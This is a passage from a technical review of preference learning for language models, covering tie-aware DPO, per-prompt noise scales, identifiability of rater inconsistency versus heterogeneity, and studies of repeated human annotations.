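The researchers' remedy also gives each answer a normal distribution of rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues drew the two answers' rewards independently, but this method lets them be correlated, as in Thurstone's original law. In training, the correlation is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant, so near-copies can receive similar rewards. A difference in reward within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training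 adjusts the distributions until the predicted shares of these labels match the annotators' actual shares.

The new method matched the accuracy of Bradley-Terry and detected contested pairs better. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5 detected them better still, by picking out answers likely to receive both 1s and 5s. Developers could use such models to find divisive pairs and handle them separately. But an AUROC of about 0.6 means the model ranks a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one only about six times in ten, and the model does not identify the cause of the disagreement.

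Language models acting as judges had a similar problem. With a standard prompt for comparing chatbots, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged and 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

### Letting raters declare a tie

The simplest change to the data is to let raters say that neither answer is better. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapts two classic models of data with ties for language model training.

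In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a rater declares a tie when the perceived difference is too small to notice. With d for the utility gap and α for the threshold,

P(A wins) = σ(d − α) and P(B wins) = σ(−d − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. This gives

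P(A wins) = 1/(1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2)),

where ν controls how common ties are. Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, Davidson's preserves the Bradley-Terry odds between A and B, in line with Luce's choice axiom.

Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good answers tie half the time. At a gap of 3, A then wins 87% of the time, ties 11% and loses 2% in Rao and Kupper's model. In Davidson's, the figures are 67%, 30% and 3%. Suppose a developer discards the ties and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes. The fitted gap is 3 if Davidson's model is correct but 4.0 if Rao and Kupper's is. If the developer instead forces a choice and raters flip a coin whenever they would have called a tie, the fitted gap is 1.5 under Davidson's model and 2.5 under Rao and Kupper's. The reward therefore depends partly on how raters respond when they would rather not choose.

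In training, a tie label pulls the gap between the two answers' rewards towards zero, whichever is higher. Ordinary DPO has no tie label, so it must treat one of the tied answers as the winner. Guo and colleagues point out that even if the language model already gives two tied answers equal rewards, DPO will keep raising the probability of the one recorded as preferred. Their method, a version of Rao and Kupper's model, leaves both answers' probabilities unchanged.

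Chen and colleagues measured the effect of training on tied pairs in translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, made performance worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. Adding the same pairs did not cause this loss when training used either of the two tie models. Training on ties also kept the language model closer to the reference model. But these ties were defined by close scores on an automatic measure, so the experiments give little evidence about answers that people find hard to compare for other reasons.

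In both models, a tie results from a small difference in utility. This fits two equally good answers, but it also implies that the frank reply and the encouraging one are nearly equal in value, when the rater may think a great deal depends on the choice.

### A noise scale for each prompt

A model can also represent an unclear request through the size of the noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise scale q, so that

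P(A over B) = σ(gap/q(prompt)).

If q is large, the vote can be close even when the answers differ greatly in utility.

As with any noise scale, forced choices reveal only the ratio of the reward gap between two answers to the prompt's noise scale q. Comparing more answers to the same prompt does not help, because multiplying all their reward gaps and q by 3 leaves every win rate unchanged. A single noise scale for the whole dataset at least gives every prompt the same arbitrary unit of reward, but if each prompt has its own scale, we cannot tell from the labels whether the answers to a prompt are close in quality or the prompt itself is confusing.

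Khorasani and colleagues add information about the strength of preference. Annotators in their datasets say how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale from 1 to 3. The method turns this rating into a margin, an amount by which the reward gap should exceed zero. In the main version, the loss for a recorded choice is −log σ(z), where

z = (gap − margin)/q(prompt).

The z values can determine q if the margins don't add up the way the gaps do. Suppose that annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a margin of 1. The gap from A to C equals the other two gaps combined, so adding the z values for the first two pairs and subtracting the third cancels the gaps and leaves −(1 + 1 − 1)/q, or −1/q. If the result is −0.5, then q is 2. If the margins were 1, 1 and 2, they would cancel too, and q could be anything. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the z values determine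 q unless the margins could all be differences between fixed numbers attached to the answers.

Real datasets almost never meet this condition. It held for none of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training data and for only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3, mostly because each prompt usually has just one pair of answers. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows z, but the data contain only choices and ratings.

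The practical method therefore estimates q from features of the prompt, so that similar prompts share information. It divides the prompts into five groups and trains five preliminary models, each on four of the groups. Each preliminary model scores the pairs in the group it was not trained on. A small neural network, with q limited to between 0.5 and 2, learns to predict a higher q for the kinds of prompts where the score gaps fall short of the margins. When the gap equals the margin, a comparison with q = 2 influences the final model a quarter as strongly as one with q = 0.5.

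The best version also divided each answer's reward by its length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it beat DPO on 68.0% of 400 test prompts and 65.3% of another 800, according to a separate reward model. The same method with q fixed at 1 won 62.0% and 56.6%, so the learned scale accounts for part of the gain. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the win rates against GPT-4-Turbo were 21.6% with the learned scale, 17.8% with the fixed one and 16.4% for DPO.

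These gains do not show that q measures ambiguity. Khorasani and colleagues say it may also reflect a hard task or errors in the preliminary models, and they prove that differences in how much answer lengths vary can alone produce different values of q. The method also assumes that a rating of 3 means the same amount of reward for every prompt. Annotators might instead use the rating to show how sure they are, which would again reveal only the ratio. In HelpSteer3, when all but one of a pair's annotators agreed strongly, the remaining one was more likely to agree too, but this fits either meaning.

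### Several priorities in one rater

A rater torn between the frank and the encouraging reply has what *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) calls internal pluralism. In the paper's model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight. For every comparison, the person adds up the evidence for A and the evidence for B separately. The person is indifferent if both sums are small, and conflicted if both are large and close to each other.

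A random utility model uses only the difference between the total evidence for each option. Suppose the evidence is 0.45 for the frank reply and 0.40 for the encouraging one, while for two nearly identical replies it is 0.05 and 0. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so the model predicts the same choice probability, although the first choice is agonising and the second trivial. Flanigan and Si prove that the usual random utility models are the special case of their model in which nobody is indifferent or conflicted and each decision can be judged on its own.

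Some evidence suggests that people do feel such conflict. Flanigan and Si reanalysed interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs on two or more choices. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Choices between chatbot answers are usually less serious, so conflict may be rarer there.

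To measure the effect of forced answers, the researchers simulated people with five priorities and used a standard Bradley-Terry method to learn the weights. The simulated people followed the standard model when they had a clear preference and another rule when they did not. The table shows how much utility the learned decisions lost, as a share of the range between the best and worst options.

| Rule when undecided | Average loss | Largest possible loss |
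|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the option most similar to oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

On average, coin flips distorted the learned weights only slightly because they did not favour any priority. Picking the option most similar to oneself distorted them more because it systematically shifted them towards the person's own characteristics.

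Letting people report indecision made learning their weights much faster. At a moderate level of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale up to 2. It was 0.16 with forced choices, even when the simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and 0.34 when the method discarded every question on which they were undecided. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the evidence is weak or nearly balanced, which rules out many possible weights. Asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted added almost nothing. Flanigan and Si note that real people might overuse the option to avoid thinking, and that their method chose its questions to be as informative as possible.

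Pairwise comparisons also miss priorities that concern a whole set of decisions. Suppose a person must divide two gifts between a relative and a stranger, and puts a weight of 0.9 on an equal split and 0.1 on helping family. Each comparison asks about only one gift. An equal split depends on who gets the other gift, which the comparison doesn't specify, so fairness favours neither recipient and the answers reflect only the preference for family. The learned rule therefore gives both gifts to the relative. By the person's own weights, this rule scores 0.1, against 0.95 for an equal split. No amount of pairwise data would correct the mistake. Similarly, a rater might not want a chatbot to take the same side in every political dispute, but cannot express this by comparing two answers to one question. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using those priorities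 to interpret the comparisons.

### Is an even split already the right target?

A defender of the standard model can reply that none of this is necessary. If half the raters choose each answer, the Bradley-Terry model gives both answers the same score, which seems right when neither is better. Chen and colleagues show that in this case DPO's ideal solution keeps the reference model's ratio between the two answers' probabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) likewise holds that a reward model should predict the share of users who prefer an answer.

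The reply is convincing in principle for two equally good answers, but developers rarely see the even split. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so one answer always wins. Even if four raters all choose at random, one answer gets a majority 62.5% of the time, so training on majority votes turns most exact ties into wins. These false wins should cancel out over many similar pairs, but the results on contested pairs suggest that reward models do not reliably learn the even split.

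Padmakumar and colleagues found the same weakness in a smaller test. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had a single correct answer, but only 0.57 when it had several. Whether the answers were paraphrases of each other made little difference. The researchers then asked a language model for ten simulated votes on each training pair and required a larger reward gap when the votes were closer to unanimous. This raised the correlation to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and left it almost unchanged for prompts with one.

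DPO can also turn a small departure from an even split into a strong preference. Its ideal solution takes the ratio of A's probability to B's under the reference model and multiplies it by the odds of the vote raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a vote of 60 to 40 multiplies that ratio by about 58. That may be reasonable if 20 raters prefer A and the other 80 have no view and split evenly, since everyone with an opinion agrees. It is much harder to defend if 60% of raters read the request one way and 40% the other, because the model will then almost always ignore a reading that many users intend.

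When a request has several readings, even an exact 50–50 label leaves out the most useful information. If the reference model was four times as likely to describe itself as a database as to display a command prompt, training on that label will leave the ratio unchanged. A better response might cover both readings or ask the user which one they meant, but comparing only the two original answers cannot reward either approach. Developers would have to include such responses among the options, and the judge would have to value them. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge gave responses covering several readings an average of 8.5 out of 10, but clarifying questions only 6.9. Among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real requests, they found six underspecified ones where a model had asked for clarification, and the clarifying response lost in five.

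## Can comparison data tell the three readings apart?

Developers cannot distinguish inconsistency, heterogeneity and ambiguity using only anonymous comparisons, which do not record which rater gave which answer. Collecting more of these comparisons only makes the pooled win rate more precise. Developers can separate the three readings by asking the same rater the same question twice and by letting raters decline to choose.

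### One win rate, two variances

The simplest case uses only normal distributions. Suppose raters' utility gaps between A and B have mean m and standard deviation b, and each judgment adds fresh noise with standard deviation w. A rater chooses A when their own gap plus the noise is positive. Across the population, this sum is normal with mean m and variance b² + w², so

pooled P(A over B) = Φ(m/√(b² + w²)).

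Here b measures heterogeneity and w measures inconsistency, but for a given m the win rate depends only on the sum of their squares. With m = 1.27, three different populations all give A 60% of the votes.

| Spread between raters, b | Noise within a rater, w | Pooled win rate for A | Chance that a rater asked twice gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 60% | 48% |
| 4 | 3 | 60% | 27% |
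| 5 | 0 | 60% | 0% |

More pairs of answers don't help if b and w are the same for every pair, because every win rate then depends on the same sum. Ambiguity has no separate term in this formula. It adds to w if raters guess anew each time what a vague request means, and to b if each rater keeps to one interpretation.

### Every explanation of the same vote

The problem does not depend on normal distributions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) uses no utilities or link functions. In its model, a rater comparing answers A and B prefers A, prefers B or is undecided. An undecided rater may see a tie, refuse to choose or be unable to compare the two answers. Each rater has stable probabilities for these three responses. A rater's lean is the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B.

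Three numbers then describe how the population responds to a pair. The average lean is μ. The variance of the lean across raters is τ, which Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement. The average probability of being undecided is α.

When the interface forces a choice, undecided raters flip a fair coin. The coin favours neither answer, so the pooled win rate for A is (1 + μ)/2. A vote of 60 to 40 therefore gives μ = 0.2, but it leaves τ and α open. The main theorem states exactly which values remain possible:

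α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

In the example, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and τ can be anything from 0 to 0.96 − α.

The limits hold because a rater who is undecided 30% of the time can have a lean of at most 0.7 in either direction. Averaging this constraint over all raters gives the limit on α. A lean is never larger than 1 in size, so its square is no larger than its size. The average squared lean, which equals τ + μ², is therefore at most 1 − α, and this gives the limit on τ.

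Saravanan and colleagues also show that every combination within the limits can occur. When μ = 0.2 and α = 0.3, for example, one possible population has identical raters who each prefer A 45% of the time, prefer B 25% of the time and are otherwise undecided. They all have the same lean, so τ is 0. In another population, 45% of raters always prefer A, 25% always prefer B and 30% are always undecided, which gives the highest possible τ, 0.66. Combining the two populations in different proportions produces every value of τ in between.

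Therefore, no test using only anonymous comparisons can reliably distinguish two populations with the same μ. If the test identifies one of them correctly 90% of the time, it misidentifies the other 90% of the time, however many labels it uses. Asking about more pairs doesn't help either, because the model doesn't restrict how a rater's preferences on one pair relate to those on another.

The theorem also limits what a fitted noise term can mean. Khorasani and colleagues do not assume that their noise scale for each prompt recovers annotation noise.

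### Asking the same rater twice

Repeated questions identify τ. Score a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, so that the product of two answers is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. If a rater's two answers are independent, their product averages the square of the rater's lean. Over all raters, this comes to μ² + τ. For two different raters, the product averages only μ². Converting these averages into rates of disagreement gives

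(disagreement between two raters) − (disagreement of one rater asked twice) = τ/2.

The table applies this to the three readings of the 60 votes for A and adds a fourth population in which everyone is often undecided.

| Population | τ | α | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 60 always prefer A, 40 always prefer B | 0.96 | 0 | 48% | 0% |
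| 20 always prefer A, 80 are always undecided | 0.16 | 0.8 | 48% | 40% |
| Everyone prefers A 20% of the time and is otherwise undecided | 0 | 0.8 | 48% | 48% |

Disagreement between raters is the same in every row because it depends only on the pooled win rate. Repeats clearly show that the second population is made up of firm camps, but they cannot separate the first population from the fourth, because a rater who flips a coin when undecided looks just like one who has a weak and unstable preference.

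The 40% in the third row doesn't prove that anyone is undecided, either. Suppose half the raters choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time, and nobody is ever undecided. The pooled win rate is still 60%, and a rater asked twice still gives different answers 40% of the time on average.

Even a precise estimate of τ would not show that raters have different values. Saravanan and colleagues note that stable differences can also arise when raters apply different scoring rules or interpret the task differently.

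### Letting raters decline to choose

If raters can abstain, developers can measure α directly, because α is the share of raters who abstain. In the first two populations, no one would abstain and raters would still split 60 to 40. In the other two, 20% would choose A and 80% would abstain. Developers therefore cannot tell inconsistent raters from firm camps by abstentions alone, and need repeats as well to distinguish all four populations.

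A single "neither" button shows only the total share of undecided raters. Developers need separate buttons to learn how many raters consider the answers equal and how many cannot compare them.

Flanigan and Si give a moral reason for recording indecision. Under forced choice, a confident answer and a reluctant one look identical in the data, but they may not deserve the same authority.

Assuming that undecided raters flip a fair coin is generous, because they may favour the longer answer or the one they see first. Suppose 80 raters are undecided and choose A 75% of the time, while the other 20 all prefer B. A gets 60 votes out of 100, although everyone with an opinion prefers B. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the bias is unknown, forced choices don't even identify μ. Randomising the order of the answers would cancel out a preference for the first one, but not a preference for the longer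 one.

A developer can check for such a bias by letting some raters abstain and making others choose. If raters who would abstain split evenly when forced to choose, and the option to abstain doesn't change what raters prefer, A's lead over B should be the same in both groups. In the biased example, A would lead by 20 points when raters must choose and trail by 20 points when they can abstain. A difference between the groups could also mean that the option changes how raters behave.

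### How many answers the tests need

Firm camps are easy to detect. If inconsistency alone explained the disagreement, five raters who each answered the same question twice would all repeat their first answers less than 4% of the time. Smaller differences need more data. It takes about 150 raters, each answering twice, to distinguish a 40% rate of changed answers from a 48% rate at two standard errors.

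Saravanan and colleagues also give sample sizes that guarantee the right decision about a comparison. Their rule is to collect more information if α exceeds its threshold, personalise if only τ exceeds its threshold, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. Suppose τ and α are each at least 0.1 from their thresholds. Then about 61,000 anonymous labels, 15,000 repeated pairs of answers and 960 labels with the option to abstain are enough to make the right decision about one comparison with 95% probability. These are worst-case guarantees, so much smaller samples may be enough in practice.

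The simulations used much smaller samples, with 512 anonymous labels per comparison and between 2 and 64 observations of each other type. Saravanan and colleagues created three kinds of comparison with the same win rates, one kind for each decision. A rule using only anonymous labels did little better than guessing. With repeats added, the rule identified the comparisons that called for personalisation but confused those that needed more information with those that were merely noisy. With abstentions added instead, it identified the comparisons that needed more information but did not separate the other two kinds. It reliably recovered all three decisions only when it had both repeats and abstentions. The simulated raters followed the model exactly, so the results confirm the mathematics but are not evidence of how people behave.

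Even the smaller samples are far larger than the handful of labels that most preference datasets have for each pair. A developer who only wants to know the average τ across a dataset needs just three labels per pair, two from one rater and one from another. With a few hundred such pairs, the developer could detect an average difference of 8 percentage points between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater gives a different answer the second time.

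### When a rater remembers the first answer

The formula for τ assumes that, given a rater's stable probabilities, the second answer is independent of the first, which would be false if raters remembered their first answers. Suppose inconsistent raters, who each choose A 60% of the time, remember and repeat their first answer half the time. They would disagree with themselves 24% of the time instead of 48%, and the formula would give τ = 0.48 although the true value is 0. If they remembered only one time in six, their self-disagreement rate would be 40%, the same as in the population with 80 undecided raters.

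A longer delay between the two questions should make raters less likely to remember their first answer, but it also gives them time to change. A mood that lasts all afternoon affects both answers if the developer repeats the question an hour later, so it adds to τ. If the developer waits a month, the mood affects only one answer and counts as inconsistency. An estimate of τ therefore measures differences between raters that last at least as long as the delay.

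Developers could disguise the repeat by rewording the question or swapping the order of the answers. But a rater may then change their choice because of the new wording or order, which would make them look more inconsistent than they are.

### Choosing among three answers

If raters do have different tastes, a developer may want to know what those tastes are. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies this with the mixed logit model, in which each rater puts their own weights on the features of an answer. It shows that if each rater makes only one choice between two answers, the developer can't learn the raters' tastes, even with an unlimited number of raters.

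The proof uses two groups of equal size with exactly opposite weights. If one group chooses A with probability σ(d), the other chooses it with probability σ(−d), which equals 1 − σ(d). The average is 50% on every pair, however strong the groups' preferences are. Raters with no preferences would produce the same result.

Asking raters to choose the best of three answers can reveal such groups. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer differ only in length, and raters choose with logistic noise. Half the raters gain 3 units of utility at each step up in length, and the other half lose 3 units. Votes split evenly on every pair. But when raters choose among all three, the long and short answers each get about 48% of the votes, and the medium one gets about 5%. If raters had no preferences, each answer would get a third.

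Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from a 2012 paper by Fox and colleagues. Under this theorem, if unlimited raters each choose once from at least three answers, their choices determine the whole distribution of weights. The weights must not take extreme values too often, a condition that common distributions such as the normal satisfy. The features of the answers must vary enough, including near zero, to separate one taste from another. Raters' weights must also be independent of the questions and answers they see. This condition may fail when raters write their own prompts, because people with different tastes may ask about different things.

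The theorem also assumes a logistic choice rule and a reward that is a linear function of known features. Within that model, it shows how weights vary across judgments, but not whether the different weights belong to different people. The votes would be the same if every rater switched at random between loving long answers and loving short ones as they would be if some raters always loved long answers and the rest always loved short ones. This is McFadden's equivalence again, and a developer would need to ask the same raters repeated questions to tell the two cases apart. Saravanan and colleagues see the methods as complementary, because repeats show whether lasting differences exist and choices among three answers show what those differences are.

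Many two-way choices from the same rater can also reveal that rater's weights, if the comparisons vary enough to cover every feature. The number needed grows with the number of features, so a reward model with 4,000 features would require at least 4,000 comparisons from each rater.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested how much a third option helps, using simulated people who chose phrases that suited their personality, such as "act wild and crazy". There were three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each person made one choice. The training method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to and training a language model for each group. The table shows how often the best model for each personality ranked new pairs correctly.

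| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results stayed far below those obtained when the personalities were known. Accuracy on the third personality fell slightly. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and this experiment suggests that recovering the groups from a finite sample is difficult.

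### When many answers reveal the mixture

Two-way choices can sometimes reveal hidden groups if the developer assumes more about those groups. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers exactly two groups, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. It proves that with five or more answers, the pooled win rates almost always determine both groups' scores and sizes without any record of who gave which label, although they don't determine which group is which.

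Four answers aren't enough because they give six win rates but leave seven unknowns: three scores for each of the two groups, with one answer fixed at zero, and the share of raters in the first group. Five answers give ten win rates and nine unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so the proof also uses algebraic geometry to show that if a suitable example has only one solution, almost all other cases do too. The researchers check by computer that such an example has only one solution.

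The exceptions include two groups of equal size with opposite scores, since they split every pair evenly. Exact symmetry is unlikely, but nearly symmetric groups would produce win rates close to 50%, and small errors in those rates could greatly change the estimated scores. The proof doesn't account for such errors because it assumes the analyst knows every win rate exactly.

This result is consistent with the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues, who assume no connection between a rater's preferences on different pairs. With two Bradley-Terry groups, those preferences are strongly connected, because each group's scores must explain all its choices. Chidambaram and colleagues also assume a connection, but they allow any distribution of weights, so many more populations could produce the same votes.

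Recovering two groups also does not prove that they contain different people. Suppose half the raters follow a Bradley-Terry model and the other half always choose at random. Every pair would have the same win rate if all the raters followed that model but chose at random half the time through inattention, a lapse rate of 50%. No number of answers would distinguish these cases, but asking raters the same questions twice could.

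Recording which rater gave each label makes the problem easier. *One for All* (2022) assumes that each person prefers items closer to a personal ideal and that everyone shares the same measure of distance. It calculates how many items and how many comparisons per person are enough to determine both the ideals and the measure, starting with the idealised case of noiseless answers. Anonymous comparisons also leave average utility undetermined, but Shirali and colleagues find that even minimal information about the annotators allows some improvement, and that full feedback from each type of user is enough to learn the language model with the highest average utility.

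### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when the model is wrong

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data and makes no assumption about utilities or noise. Anonymous comparisons give a win rate for each pair of answers to each question. If some set of scores reproduces all these win rates through the logistic curve, a reward model trained with Bradley-Terry on unlimited data will learn those scores.

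If no such scores exist, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates, measured by the KL divergence for each pair and weighted by how often that pair appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on which comparisons the developers collect, and can change even when raters' preferences stay the same. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, all three answers get the same score. If A is compared with C half as often as the other pairs are compared, A ranks first, 0.1 above B. If A is compared with C twice as often, C ranks first.

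Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of generating data that makes the Bradley-Terry model exactly right without any noise from a rater. For each question, the developer draws the chosen answer from a pool of good answers and, independently, the rejected answer from a pool of bad ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the good pool to its frequency in the bad pool. Suppose answer X makes up 30% of the good pool and 10% of the bad one, while Y makes up 10% and 20%. X is chosen over Y with probability 0.3 × 0.2 and Y over X with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so X wins six times as often. The scores are log 3 and log ½, and their difference is log 6, which matches the six-to-one odds under the Bradley-Terry model.

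A good Bradley-Terry fit is not evidence that raters are inconsistent, because the data may not come from raters. The model can fail when the two answers depend on each other, for example when the developer edits the rejected answer to produce the chosen one.

In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues compared a dataset that followed a Bradley-Terry model with one that did not. They designed the second dataset so that the closest Bradley-Terry model was the same for both. With 131,072 comparisons, training came close to the target scores on both datasets, with typical errors of 0.10 and 0.07. But the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset and 6.6 points on the second. More data would bring the scores closer to their target but would not remove the win-rate error on the second dataset. A developer with one label per pair would find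 that error hard to notice, because no single pair has a measured win rate to compare with the prediction.

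## What do repeated and multi-rater measurements show?

Researchers have rarely asked people to compare the same two language model answers twice. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people rated or categorised texts, then did so again later. In several of these studies, raters changed their answers a quarter to a third of the time, so much of the disagreement in pooled data comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. Raters also differ from one another in lasting ways, most clearly when they judge what a sentence implies.

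### Repeating a pairwise comparison

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one of the few direct tests. Participants saw two answers to a question they had previously asked a chatbot. The chatbot had used stored facts about the participant in only one of them. Participants chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Ignoring ties, this is the rate for a rater who picks A with probability 0.8 on each occasion, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

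Participants repeated 34 of 46 "much better" choices (73.9%) and 17 of 29 "slightly better" ones (58.6%). A random utility model predicts this pattern, because noise is less likely to reverse a large utility gap than a small one. But the difference could be due to chance, since it is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11.

The results support the view that individual raters are inconsistent, with two limits. Someone who moved from a preference to a tie counted as having changed, so the rate of outright reversals may be below 32%. The study also can't measure lasting differences between people, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and no two participants judged the same pair.

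Most preference datasets have the opposite problem, because several raters judge each pair but no rater judges it twice. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers treat this figure as a practical upper limit for a reward model's accuracy and attribute most of their own model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs.

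Neither conclusion follows from the agreement rate. If every expert chooses A with probability 0.8, two experts agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts A matches an expert's choice 80% of the time. Without repeated ratings from each expert, the disagreement could come from either inconsistency or different tastes.

Reading behaviour offers a little evidence that some choices are difficult. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two answers before choosing between them. Annotators who went back and forth between the answers at least twice, which the researchers interpret as indecision, disagreed with others more often. This is consistent with the pair being ambiguous, but the behaviour doesn't show whether it was unclear to everyone or only to that reader.

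### Labelling the same text twice

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. They then had sixteen annotators label 50 texts in each of four tasks and relabel them two weeks later. The tasks were to decide whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression such as "it" referred to something. The researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had often disagreed.

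| Task | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 points |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 points |
| Entailment (one sentence following from another) | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 points |
| Reference | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 points |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 7.5 points |

The last column reflects lasting differences between raters, by the same logic as the earlier formula for repeated questions. Overall, if the raters had been identical but just as inconsistent, they would still have disagreed 25.8% of the time, about three-quarters of the actual rate. This suggests that inconsistency causes more of the disagreement than lasting differences do, at least on texts that people find contentious. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran,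 2023) reports a similar self-agreement rate for hate speech, 74.5%.

Of the four judgments, entailment showed the largest lasting differences between raters, even though offensiveness might seem the most personal. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) also points to differences between people on this task. Annotators could select several labels if they were unsure, but they chose only one in 83% of responses. They had therefore usually made up their minds at the time, although they might have chosen differently on another day.

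Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to sort individual texts. A text would count as subjective if raters agreed with themselves but not with each other, and as ambiguous, difficult or poorly annotated if both kinds of agreement were low. Two other researchers read the texts and labelled them subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two often disagreed, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 across the tasks, and their labels had no significant relationship with the agreement rates, so the experiment failed to separate subjectivity from ambiguity.

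The study also found little sign that a few careless people caused most of the inconsistency. Individual self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 texts per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. The sample may have been unusually uniform, though, because the researchers recruited only workers with perfect approval records, and 14 of the 30 who started did not finish.

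Abercrombie and colleagues found two earlier experiments that varied the delay between rounds, one from a week to a month and the other from minutes to days. In both, annotators became less consistent as the delay grew.

### Disagreements that did not last

Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had three annotators rate how subjective 1,000 Estonian texts were, from 0 to 100. Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again, including 220 on which one annotator's first score had differed by more than 50 points from the average of the other two.

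The two annotators' new scores correlated at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores, but at 0.678 with each other, which is close to their first-round correlation of 0.627 across all 1,000 texts. If their original conflicts had reflected lasting differences, many should have reappeared. The result therefore supports inconsistency as the explanation for those conflicts.

Selecting texts with extreme conflicts exaggerates the effect. Some of these conflicts arose because an annotator happened to give an unusual score, so a second round would bring the scores closer together even if nobody had reconsidered anything. The low correlations with earlier scores are therefore a poor guide to how consistent annotators typically are. The third annotator, who had given 625 texts a score of exactly 0 or 100, did not take part in the second round, and that person's disagreements might have persisted.

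Some of the variation had causes that a random noise term would hide. One annotator suspected that a text seemed more objective when it followed several subjective ones. In the first round, the annotators' stated confidence was almost unrelated to how much they disagreed.

A rater can also be more consistent on one part of a task than on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as contact or negotiation. The expert annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels were not, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had designed the labelling scheme.

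In two of the myths, the expert went through much the same functions each time but often started them one step earlier or later, so the changes were not independent from one passage to the next. The study is clear evidence of inconsistency, but it had only one reader, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

### Splitting the variation into parts

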